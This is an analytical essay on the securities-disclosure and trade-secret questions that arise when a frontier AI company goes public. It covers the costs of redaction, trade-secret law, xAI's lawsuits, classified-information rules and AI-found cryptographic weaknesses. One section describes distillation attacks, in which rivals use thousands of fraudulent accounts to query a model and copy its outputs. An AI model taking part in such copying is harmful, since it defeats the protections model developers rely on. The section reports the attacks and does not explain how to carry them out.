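Suppose a company redacts its contracts and sells 100 million shares at $100 each, raising $10 billion. The shares close at $125 on the first day. If the company had redacted nothing and the shares had still closed at $125, underpricing of 18% would imply an offer price of about $105.93 ($125 ÷ 1.18). It would have raised $10.59 billion from the same shares, so redaction cost it about $590 million.

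It could instead have raised the same $10 billion by selling 94.4 million shares. The 5.6 million unsold shares would have been worth about $700 million at the close, or 7% of the offering. Redaction in effect transferred that amount from the existing owners to the IPO buyers.

Whether keeping the secret is worth $700 million depends partly on how much of the company is for sale. If the 100 million shares are 5% of the company, the whole company is worth $250 billion at the closing price, and redaction pays for itself if it protects 0.28% of that value. If they are half of the company, the company is worth $25 billion, and redaction has to protect 2.8%. Redaction therefore makes more financial sense for a huge company selling a small stake, as Anthropic did, than for a typical company going public.

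The estimate assumes that redaction causes all of the extra underpricing. If some of it is due to other differences between companies that redact and those that don't, publishing the contracts would recover less than $700 million. The estimate also assumes that publication wouldn't change the closing price. If the hidden terms were bad, disclosure would lower that price, and secrecy would benefit the existing owners at the expense of buyers who paid too much.

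### From small companies to a trillion-dollar AI company

Anthropic resembles the redacting companies in Boone and colleagues' sample in being young, backed by venture capital and in a competitive industry with heavy research costs. But most companies that went public in the sample period raised less than $1 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, less than the sample's average rise of 21%, but we can't tell from one IPO how much of that rise was due to redaction.

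Redaction probably affects trading costs less at larger companies. At a small drug company, a single licence may account for most of the value, and only a few analysts may follow the shares. Many more people study a company like Anthropic, and its suppliers' filings disclose some of what it leaves out. Shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars also trade so heavily that dealers charge very little for each trade. The potential losses do not shrink with size, however, because one harsh clause in a computing contract could cost Anthropic's shareholders more than a small drug company is worth.

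The evidence that redaction protects valuable secrets also comes mainly from research and licensing agreements, where Tian and Yu found the gains, whereas Anthropic's redactions include chip prices and the terms on which its lenders can convert loans into shares. Google and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic in AI, already know the terms of their own agreements with it. Redaction hides those terms from other rivals and future lenders, but also from shareholders.

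These studies also don't cover contracts that a company never files. Researchers who count brackets or SEC orders miss a document that is absent, such as a separate letter setting out a lender's fees. They would therefore classify a company that filed one redacted lease as more secretive than a company that filed no lease.

Buyers in Anthropic's IPO could not have used Bao and colleagues' method, which relies on short selling, because the shares were not yet trading and short sellers had none to borrow. Outsiders can now apply it to any contracts that Anthropic redacts in later reports. They will have to wait until late 2029 to compare Anthropic's performance with its rivals' over three years, the period Boone and colleagues used.

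## Trade secrets: how training methods are protected and how a filing could expose them

A frontier AI company can redact terms from the contracts it has to file, but its most valuable secrets are its methods of training models, and few of those appear in such contracts. It can usually leave these methods out of the prospectus because the disclosure rules cover the business and its risks and require little engineering detail. Publishing a method would end the company's right under trade-secret law to stop rivals from using it.

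### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Nearly every state has also adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. Both protect information of a qualifying kind only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret, including formulas, methods, code and collections of data. Knowledge of what fails can also qualify. If a company spends $200 million finding out that a training method does not work, a rival that learns this can avoid the same expense.

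A trade secret's value has to come from secrecy. Information does not qualify if people in the industry generally know it or, under the federal Act, if they could readily work it out by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). In 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the accused company must prove that others could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. An AI company suing over a training method should therefore expect to have to prove that rivals could not easily have found it themselves.

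An owner's efforts to protect a trade secret need to be reasonable, not perfect. Anthropic's delay in training a new model would be useful evidence of such efforts. The company told investors that it had put off pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Few companies can show a court that they gave up a month of development to protect a secret. A defendant could respond by quoting Anthropic's warnings that its safeguards have failed in the past, but a company should not lose protection for giving a candid risk warning.

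Unlike the owner of a trade secret, a patent holder can stop others from using an invention even if they came up with it independently, generally for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. This trade suits training methods poorly, because the owner could rarely tell whether a rival was using the method inside the rival's own data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told WIRED in 2012 that the company had essentially no patents because Chinese competitors would treat them as a recipe book.

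A confidentiality agreement can cover information that is not a trade secret, but it binds only the people who sign it. Under the SEC's redaction rules, a company may not black out a material contract term just because it is a trade secret.

### What a company loses by publishing

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered what the owner of a trade secret loses when it is disclosed. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the agency publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

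The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, and that the owner loses that property once others learn the secret or are allowed to use it. Monsanto could still use the data itself, but that made no difference, because the data's value as a secret came from competitors not having it.

Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for material that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could have a claim for data from those years. It had no claim for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to apply anyway.

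A company that files a registration statement is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because sellers of shares have had to make disclosures since 1933 and no company has to sell shares to the public. The company could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit granted in exchange for part of the growers' crop, and argue that selling shares is ordinary commerce too. After nine decades of mandatory disclosure, this argument would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the company might receive only compensation, because a court cannot undo the disclosure.

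If a company accidentally posts a training method on EDGAR, it can replace the document, but a rival that has already read it learned the method from a public source and may generally use it.

### The exemption that Congress repealed

Section 24(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 originally provided that nothing in the Act required, or allowed the SEC to require, "the revealing of trade secrets or processes" in a document filed under it. A company could also object to the publication of other information in its filings, and the SEC could then release that information only if it judged that disclosure was in the public interest.

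Congress removed the trade-secret clause in 1975, when it rewrote section 24 to fit the Freedom of Information Act. The section now deals mainly with how the SEC handles the records it holds.

The old clause would not have helped Anthropic in its IPO even if it were still in force. It covered filings under the 1934 Act, such as annual reports, but a prospectus falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which protected only certain contract terms. The two may have differed because the 1934 Act imposed reporting on companies whose shares already traded, while the 1933 Act applied to companies that chose to raise money from the public.

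Item 402 of Regulation S-K, which covers executive pay, still has an explicit exception for trade secrets. A company that ties bonuses to a performance target may keep the target secret if publishing it would reveal a trade secret or similar confidential information and cause competitive harm. The company must then tell investors how hard the target will be to reach. For example, an AI company could withhold the exact training-cost target in its chief executive's bonus plan and describe it as difficult.

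### How close the disclosure rules come to a training method

AI companies guard several kinds of technical knowledge. A data mixture is the proportions of web pages, code, books and other material in the training data. A training recipe sets out the stages of training and the settings for each. Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated tasks, usually graded automatically, that a model practises by trial and error. Efficiency gains let a company train or run an equally good model with less computing. Companies also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that result from all this work.

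Each of these can be a trade secret, and Regulation S-K demands little technical detail about any of them:

| Secret | Main weakness of its protection | Nearest disclosure rules | What investors are entitled to learn, if material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data mixture | Rivals use many of the same sources | Items 101, 103 and 105 | Dependence on particular data suppliers, and lawsuits over copyright |
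| Training recipe | Engineers remember it when they change jobs | Item 101 | The status of work on new models |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Outside firms that build them may sell similar ones to rivals | Items 101 and 303 | Large spending commitments and dependence on a supplier |
| Efficiency gains | Rivals may find the same improvement | Item 303 | How much costs have changed, and why |
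| Model weights | A thief can copy them all at once | Item 105, and Item 106 in annual reports | The risk of theft, and how the company manages cybersecurity |

The disclosure requirements are general. Item 101, for instance, requires a company to describe the resources that matter to its business, and it lists raw materials, patents, trademarks and licences as examples but does not mention trade secrets. A company can meet the requirement on new products by disclosing that it is training a more capable model.

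Financial figures are more likely to reveal something about training. Suppose a company reports that it spent $5 billion on computing for training last year, and a rival knows that the type of chip the company uses rents for about $2.50 an hour. The rival can estimate that the company used 2 billion chip-hours, or about 228,000 chips running all year. This reveals the scale of the training but not the method. If spending fell sharply while the models kept improving, rivals would also learn that a cheaper method probably exists, which could persuade them to look for it.

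A company is most likely to have to explain a method because of something it volunteers. If it claims that a proprietary technique gives it a lasting cost advantage, while knowing that a competitor has found the same technique, it has told a half-truth and would have to add the missing fact or drop the claim. A company that says little about its technology is less likely to need such corrections.

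### Distillation

Rivals can learn from a model without seeing its weights or training recipe. In distillation, they send the stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that third parties have tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, including through systematic automated queries, and may keep trying. If they succeed, competitors could offer similar products at lower cost and without Anthropic's safety controls. Anthropic also describes its weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

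The warning correctly says that the attempts have already happened. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

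Trade-secret law probably offers little protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that a model's ordinary answers are not secret because anyone with an account can obtain them. The best counter-argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a company pursue a trade-secret claim against a competitor accused of copying huge numbers of insurance quotes from its public website, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Federal trade-secret law lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret, which would cover fake accounts, but a company must still identify a secret that those accounts obtained. Sokhansanj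 thinks a claim would be stronger if distillers could extract a model's full hidden reasoning, but sees no evidence that they can.

Companies can still sue for breach of their terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, might also apply if someone uses false identities to regain access after being cut off. Ordinary breaches of the terms are generally not enough to trigger it.

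The legal label matters less to investors than how quickly distillation erodes a company's lead. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation but called it far from the only factor in their progress. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures fit the view that other factors matter too. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, compared with MiniMax's 13 million, yet Sokhansanj ranks DeepSeek's models among China's most powerful.

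SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok model. Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and testified that AI companies generally do this to one another. SpaceX's investors therefore need to consider both how far competitors can copy Grok and whether xAI's own practices could lead to a claim against it.

A company can keep distillers out only by restricting the access it sells. It can hide the model's reasoning steps, limit the number of queries or block suspicious accounts, but it cannot keep the model's answers secret from the customers who buy them. Leaving technical details out of the prospectus does not reduce this risk.

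### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Secrets also leak through employees. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies increasingly bring trade-secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual-property law gives AI technology little protection.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to get at the secrets behind Grok. It made accusations against eight former employees, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, and alleged that two of them had taken source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter. xAI did not allege that the recruiter had told them to take it.

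Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI file a new complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). The new complaint centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li, according to Konduparty (2026). Lin dismissed it on 15 June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she distinguished asking a new hire to talk about past work from encouraging theft.

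xAI lost because it could not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used its code. The decision did not depend on whether the code was a trade secret. Knowing acquisition or use is hard for any company to plausibly allege at the start of a case, since the evidence is usually inside the rival's systems. A company may have a good claim against an employee who copied files but not against the competitor that hired the employee.

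A company that protects its methods through trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements could still lose its lead when a few engineers leave, so investors should take only limited comfort from a statement that it has these protections. They would learn more from knowing how much the company depends on a small group of researchers and whether any of them have recently left for competitors.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

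xAI has also tried to stop a government from making it disclose information about its training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the company used synthetic data (data that a computer generated). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. Some AI safety laws let companies black out trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such exception.

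xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets and that California would be taking them without compensation. It posted a limited summary the next day. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) recounts, he accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had even acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

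A company that sues to protect a trade secret has to describe it specifically enough for the judge to distinguish it from common knowledge. The description need not be public, because courts can seal documents. A general claim that everything about the company's training data is secret avoids revealing information, but it is too vague for the judge to assess.

xAI also argued that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this claim would succeed, which was not enough to suspend the law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information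 would end.

xAI's strongest point is that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. Its opponents reply that the law asks for very little. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to the ingredient label on food and points out that the law does not require the datasets, algorithms or source code.

Ingredient lists can be trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down as a taking a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish them. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it does not expressly require a company to rank its data sources or give their proportions, the details a competitor would most want.

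The reasoning in *Monsanto* also helps California with new models, since a company now knows the law's terms before it offers a model there. It helps less with models from 2022 to September 2024, when the state enacted the law, because their developers could not have taken the law into account.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries of their training data. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. This would be of almost no use to a competitor, or to an investor comparing OpenAI's data with anyone else's. If the Ninth Circuit lets California demand much more detail, AI companies could end up publishing more about their training data on their websites than in their prospectuses.

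### Whether investors can value methods they cannot see

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they know it, and that once they know it, they no longer need to pay for it. Confidentiality agreements solve this problem for private investors, but investors in an IPO have to buy shares without seeing the company's methods.

US accounting rules generally require a company to record its own research spending as an expense immediately, so a training method it developed itself does not appear on the balance sheet as an asset, however valuable it is.

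Suppose two companies report the same revenue and costs, and each earns $6 billion a year more than a typical competitor because of a similar training method. Rivals will need ten years to match the first company's method but only one year to match the second's. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, the first advantage is worth about $40 billion and the second less than $6 billion. The companies' results would not show this difference.

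The usual reply is that investors value a company by its earnings and spending, and do not need to understand how its product works. Investors have valued Coca-Cola for a century without knowing its formula. Few shareholders could judge a training recipe even if they read it, and anyone can test the models it produces.

Anthropic gave investors a good deal of this kind of evidence. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion. But investors could also see, without knowing anything about Anthropic's training methods, that the company went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes partly to short-term computing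 costs.

This reply is convincing about the methods but not about how long an advantage will last. Coca-Cola's investors can look back on decades of steady sales, while an AI company's lead may depend on a technique that is a few months old. Anthropic's results show that customers preferred its models in 2026, but investors can't tell from them whether that will still be true in 2028.

Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more information of other kinds, but still became less transparent overall. The study identified companies that relied on trade secrets from mentions in their annual reports. It also made use of the different times at which states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which changed the legal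 protection of some companies before others.

Individual companies did not choose when their state adopted the Act, so the study is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of secretive and open companies. But states may have adopted the Act for reasons connected to their local industries, and the companies studied were not AI developers. Trade secret protection lasts only while the technology stays secret, so stronger protection gives companies more reason to keep quiet.

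An AI company could tell investors more about how durable its lead is without describing its methods. It could disclose how long its past technical advantages lasted before competitors caught up, or whether its cost advantage comes mainly from better methods or from cheap computing contracts that will expire. Rivals would gain little, since they already know when they caught up. The company might still resist because a history of six-month leads would make its shares harder to sell at a high price, but trade-secret law gives no reason to withhold that kind of bad news.

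## Classified information and findings withheld for national security

Classified information is the only kind of secret that a company must leave out of its prospectus even if it matters to investors. This prohibition covers only facts that a government agency has formally classified. The law has no general exemption for the many other facts that would be dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, 17 days after Anthropic priced its shares, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and would not identify them. Neither company described the findings as classified.

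### Classified facts in a prospectus

Rule 171 under the Securities Act bars classified information from every registration statement, prospectus and other offering document, even if another rule requires the company to disclose it. The rule was still in force in June 2026, according to *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies the same prohibition to annual reports and other later filings.

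The agency responsible for the information decides whether it is classified. The company must show the agency the material before filing. It must replace whatever it omits with a written statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The statement doesn't have to indicate how much the missing information matters to investors.

The company must not disclose the information for as long as it remains classified. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, that period is often ten years and can be 25 or more. Information does not lose its classification because it leaks, under a provision reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*. A company may therefore have to leave out of its prospectus a fact that newspapers have already printed.

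Buyers probably cannot recover damages for the omission itself, because Section 19(a) of the Securities Act protects anyone who omits something in good faith to comply with an SEC rule. But Rule 171 does not permit a company to make misleading statements about the same subject. If an agency has secretly cancelled a classified contract, the company cannot tell investors that its government business is growing steadily.

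### Secret accounts and delayed hacking reports

Two other provisions are sometimes mistaken for general national security exemptions.

Public companies must normally keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, lets the head of a federal agency responsible for national security excuse a company from these duties by written directive, if the president has authorised such directives. The company could then, for example, record payments for a secret data centre under a false description. The agency must send a summary of its directives to the congressional intelligence committees each year. The section does not excuse a company from telling investors the truth in its public filings.

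The other provision, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a public company to describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Form 8-K is the form on which public companies report major events. The SEC adopted the requirement in 2023 and let the Attorney General delay a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July.

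| Rule | Who decides | What the company files instead | How long the silence lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules 171 and 0-6 | The agency responsible for the information | The agency's written statement | Until the agency declassifies the information |
| Section 13(b)(3) | An agency head with presidential authority | Nothing, because it covers internal records | One year, unless the agency head renews the directive |
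| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | The Attorney General, who notifies the SEC in writing | Nothing until the delay ends | Up to 30 days, then 30 more, then a final 60 for national security in extraordinary circumstances |

In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. The SEC is also revising many of its disclosure rules, so a company should check the current form before relying on these time limits.

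The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure applies only to Form 8-K, which a company in the middle of an IPO does not yet file. If spies copied the company's model weights a week before it priced its shares, and the theft was material, it would still have to disclose the theft in its prospectus or postpone the offering.

### Dangerous facts that nobody has classified

Under the 2009 order, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. An authorised official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Research that an AI company conducts and funds itself might not qualify.

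Agencies also restrict a great deal of unclassified material. Contractors may have to protect documents that the government labels "controlled unclassified information", and export laws limit what companies can tell foreigners about some technologies. Rule 171 covers neither category, so it does not protect a company that omits a material fact of this kind.

An informal request from an official gives a company even less protection. A security agency can ask an AI company not to mention a discovery, but no general rule lets the company use that request as a defence when a shareholder sues.

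### What investors learn about classified contracts

Classification can cover a large amount of a company's business. Reuters reported in March 2024, for example, that SpaceX was building a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, under a $1.8 billion contract. SpaceX sells a government version of its satellite service under the name Starshield.

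Disclosure rules still give investors some information about classified business. Under accounting rules, a company must disclose its revenue from any customer that provides at least a tenth of the total, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. That figure can therefore include classified work without identifying it. Item 101 of Regulation S-K also requires a company to describe any material part of its business that depends on contracts the government can end at will, as it usually can.

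Investors can also learn how much money a classified project has lost. In January 2025 Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor, reported $1.7 billion of quarterly losses on classified programmes. That July it reported another $950 million loss on a classified programme in its aircraft division. Shareholders did not learn what the company was building and had little basis for judging whether the losses would continue.

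Secrecy about a contract does not excuse insiders who trade. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, sold shares in 2001 knowing it was likely to miss its revenue targets. At his insider-trading trial, he wanted to argue that secret government contracts had made him optimistic. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in 2008, reasoning that an insider who trades on both good and bad undisclosed news has broken the law twice. It ordered a new trial for another reason, but the full court restored his conviction in 2009. An AI executive who knows of a material classified contract may therefore be unable to disclose it or sell shares.

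### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank payments, passwords and most web traffic by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a practical time. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement named no algorithm and left out the methods used.

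The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, a set of algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

The government had already issued a general warning on 2 December, when the NSA (the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions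 could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off. Neither notice included enough detail for readers to judge whether that is the case.

Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company acknowledged that the attack was not practical against the versions in use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) attributes a week of increasingly dire speculation to the confusing disclosure of the two findings and the lack of details about the secret one.

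### Whether Anthropic knew before it sold shares

Anthropic's registration statement became effective on 18 November. If the company knew of the weaknesses by then and they were material, it should have disclosed them to buyers, at least in general terms. If it found them later, it was not at fault for leaving them out of the prospectus.

No public source shows which happened. The companies say only that they made the discoveries in "recent months" and reported them promptly to the government, and they have refused to publish exact discovery timelines. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the AI companies had been discussing the issue privately since the summer. It also reports that at least three companies told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. But the article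 does not date any particular finding, and a company can report rapid progress months before it finds a weakness.

The companies may have good security reasons for withholding the dates, since a timeline could help others estimate how hard the search was. But a lawyer for IPO buyers would ask for the dates first. A judge could order Anthropic to produce them under seal and then decide the point without publishing anything about the method.

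If the discovery came after the IPO, Anthropic's disclosure duties would be looser. Federal law does not generally require a listed company to announce all material news immediately. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure but allow a company to wait in some circumstances if it keeps the news confidential.

### Was the finding material to Anthropic's investors?

One argument is that investors cared about this subject, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November amid rumours about encryption, according to the news site Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026). A rise of that size would be worth roughly $275 billion at the first-day closing price. But the rumours were exaggerated and partly concerned the other result, and a report of an upcoming Anthropic announcement also pushed the price up. The rise shows that investors would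 pay for a model that could break codes, but it doesn't show what they would have paid had they known the true finding.

Hidden good news does not harm IPO buyers, so they would need to show that the withheld finding also made the shares riskier or less valuable.

The government's reaction could have done that. VandeHei reports that officials asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He does not name their developers. A regulator that can hold back a model is a serious risk to a company whose revenue depends on releasing better ones. If a three-month delay reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth, the company would lose $1.7 billion at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could absorb that once, but it might lose its lead over competitors if its models were delayed repeatedly.

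Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The warning concerns a reaction to Anthropic's views on safety. If security officials had asked the company to stop a research project before the filing, a reader would not guess it from this warning.

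There are two good arguments on the other side. First, the weaknesses are in mathematics that everyone uses, so they are not a defect in Anthropic's product, and the cost of replacing the affected cryptography falls on the whole economy. Second, investors already knew something about what the models could do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A court could decide that the later finding added little to what investors already knew.

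However, the July attacks affected no system in use, while the later discoveries concern cryptography that people rely on now. That difference was important enough for the government to issue a national warning. Even so, the case for materiality depends mainly on what the government asked Anthropic to do, and when. A September request to pause research or hold back a model would probably have been material in November, but a mathematical result that had not yet affected Anthropic's products or plans might not have been.

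### Could Anthropic have given a safe general warning?

Both December statements were general warnings, and the companies cleared theirs with the government. This suggests that Anthropic could have put a similar sentence in its prospectus if it had known of the weaknesses in time.

The objection to even a vague warning is that attackers learn from it that there is something to find. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outsiders began to narrow the search within two days of the government's announcement. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred that the secret finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Neither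 Valsorda's inference nor the source's claim is confirmed.

Valsorda's inference depended on a clue that a prospectus would not contain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, along with its warning, published guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems which encryption methods to find and remove. The guidance had to be specific so that engineers would know what to replace, which shareholders don't need to know.

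Timing is a better reason for caution. A warning in October would have reached attackers before the NSA had told anyone how to respond. Publishing the warning and the guidance together gave defenders steps to take, but the advantage was limited because replacing cryptography takes many months and most organisations were still exposed in December.

Vague warnings also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply in the days around the announcements, while cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and take important systems down. A line about broken encryption in the prospectus for the largest IPO on record might have caused the same alarm, with no government statement to put it in context.

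Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by describing the effect on its business without mentioning cryptography. It could have written, if true, that "the government has asked us to pause some research and may delay the release of our models". An attacker would learn almost nothing from that sentence, but shareholders would learn the part of the secret that matters most to them. It would be inadequate only if the discovery threatened Anthropic in another way, such as by exposing its own weights to theft.

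### Who should decide

Anthropic is well placed to judge how a finding affects its business, but it had a strong incentive to stay silent while it was raising money. The NSA understands the danger better than any other federal agency, but its work includes breaking codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for reasons unrelated to protecting the public. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to disclose such weaknesses. He thinks the government's existing process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography at all.

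Independent cryptographers would be a useful check. A panel of 21 was able to assess Anthropic's attack within days because the papers were public, and it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. But Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the secret finding have promised not to discuss it.

Protecting investors is the SEC's job, not that of any of these groups, but the SEC did not sign the government's statement of 2 December. The companies' statement does not mention shareholders. The SEC lacks the expertise to judge whether a cryptographic detail is dangerous, and the NSA is no better equipped to decide whether a delayed model is material.

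It would make sense for a security agency to decide in writing which technical facts must stay secret for a fixed period, as the Attorney General does for hacking reports. The company would still have to disclose any material effect of those facts on its business, under the ordinary rules and liability. If the agency believed that disclosing even the effect would reveal the secret, the company would have to delay its share sale until the order expired.

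## Risk warnings detailed enough to help an attacker

Most of the dangerous facts an AI company knows are not classified, so no agency decides what it should leave out of a prospectus. The company has to judge how precisely it can describe a danger, such as misuse of its models, without helping a reader cause it.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several ways this can happen, three of which matter for a prospectus.

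A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, so a well-informed source that singles out the most potent ones saves them work.

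A risk section is prone to attention hazards, especially if it is long enough to need a summary. Such a summary is close to a list of what the company thinks could hurt it most.

Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. This matters in an IPO because readers can eventually compare the company's drafts and see exactly what it deleted. The company therefore has to keep dangerous details out of the first draft.

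Bostrom set out to catalogue these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness. A company deciding what to include in its prospectus also has to know what investors would lose if it withheld the information.

### How much detail investors need

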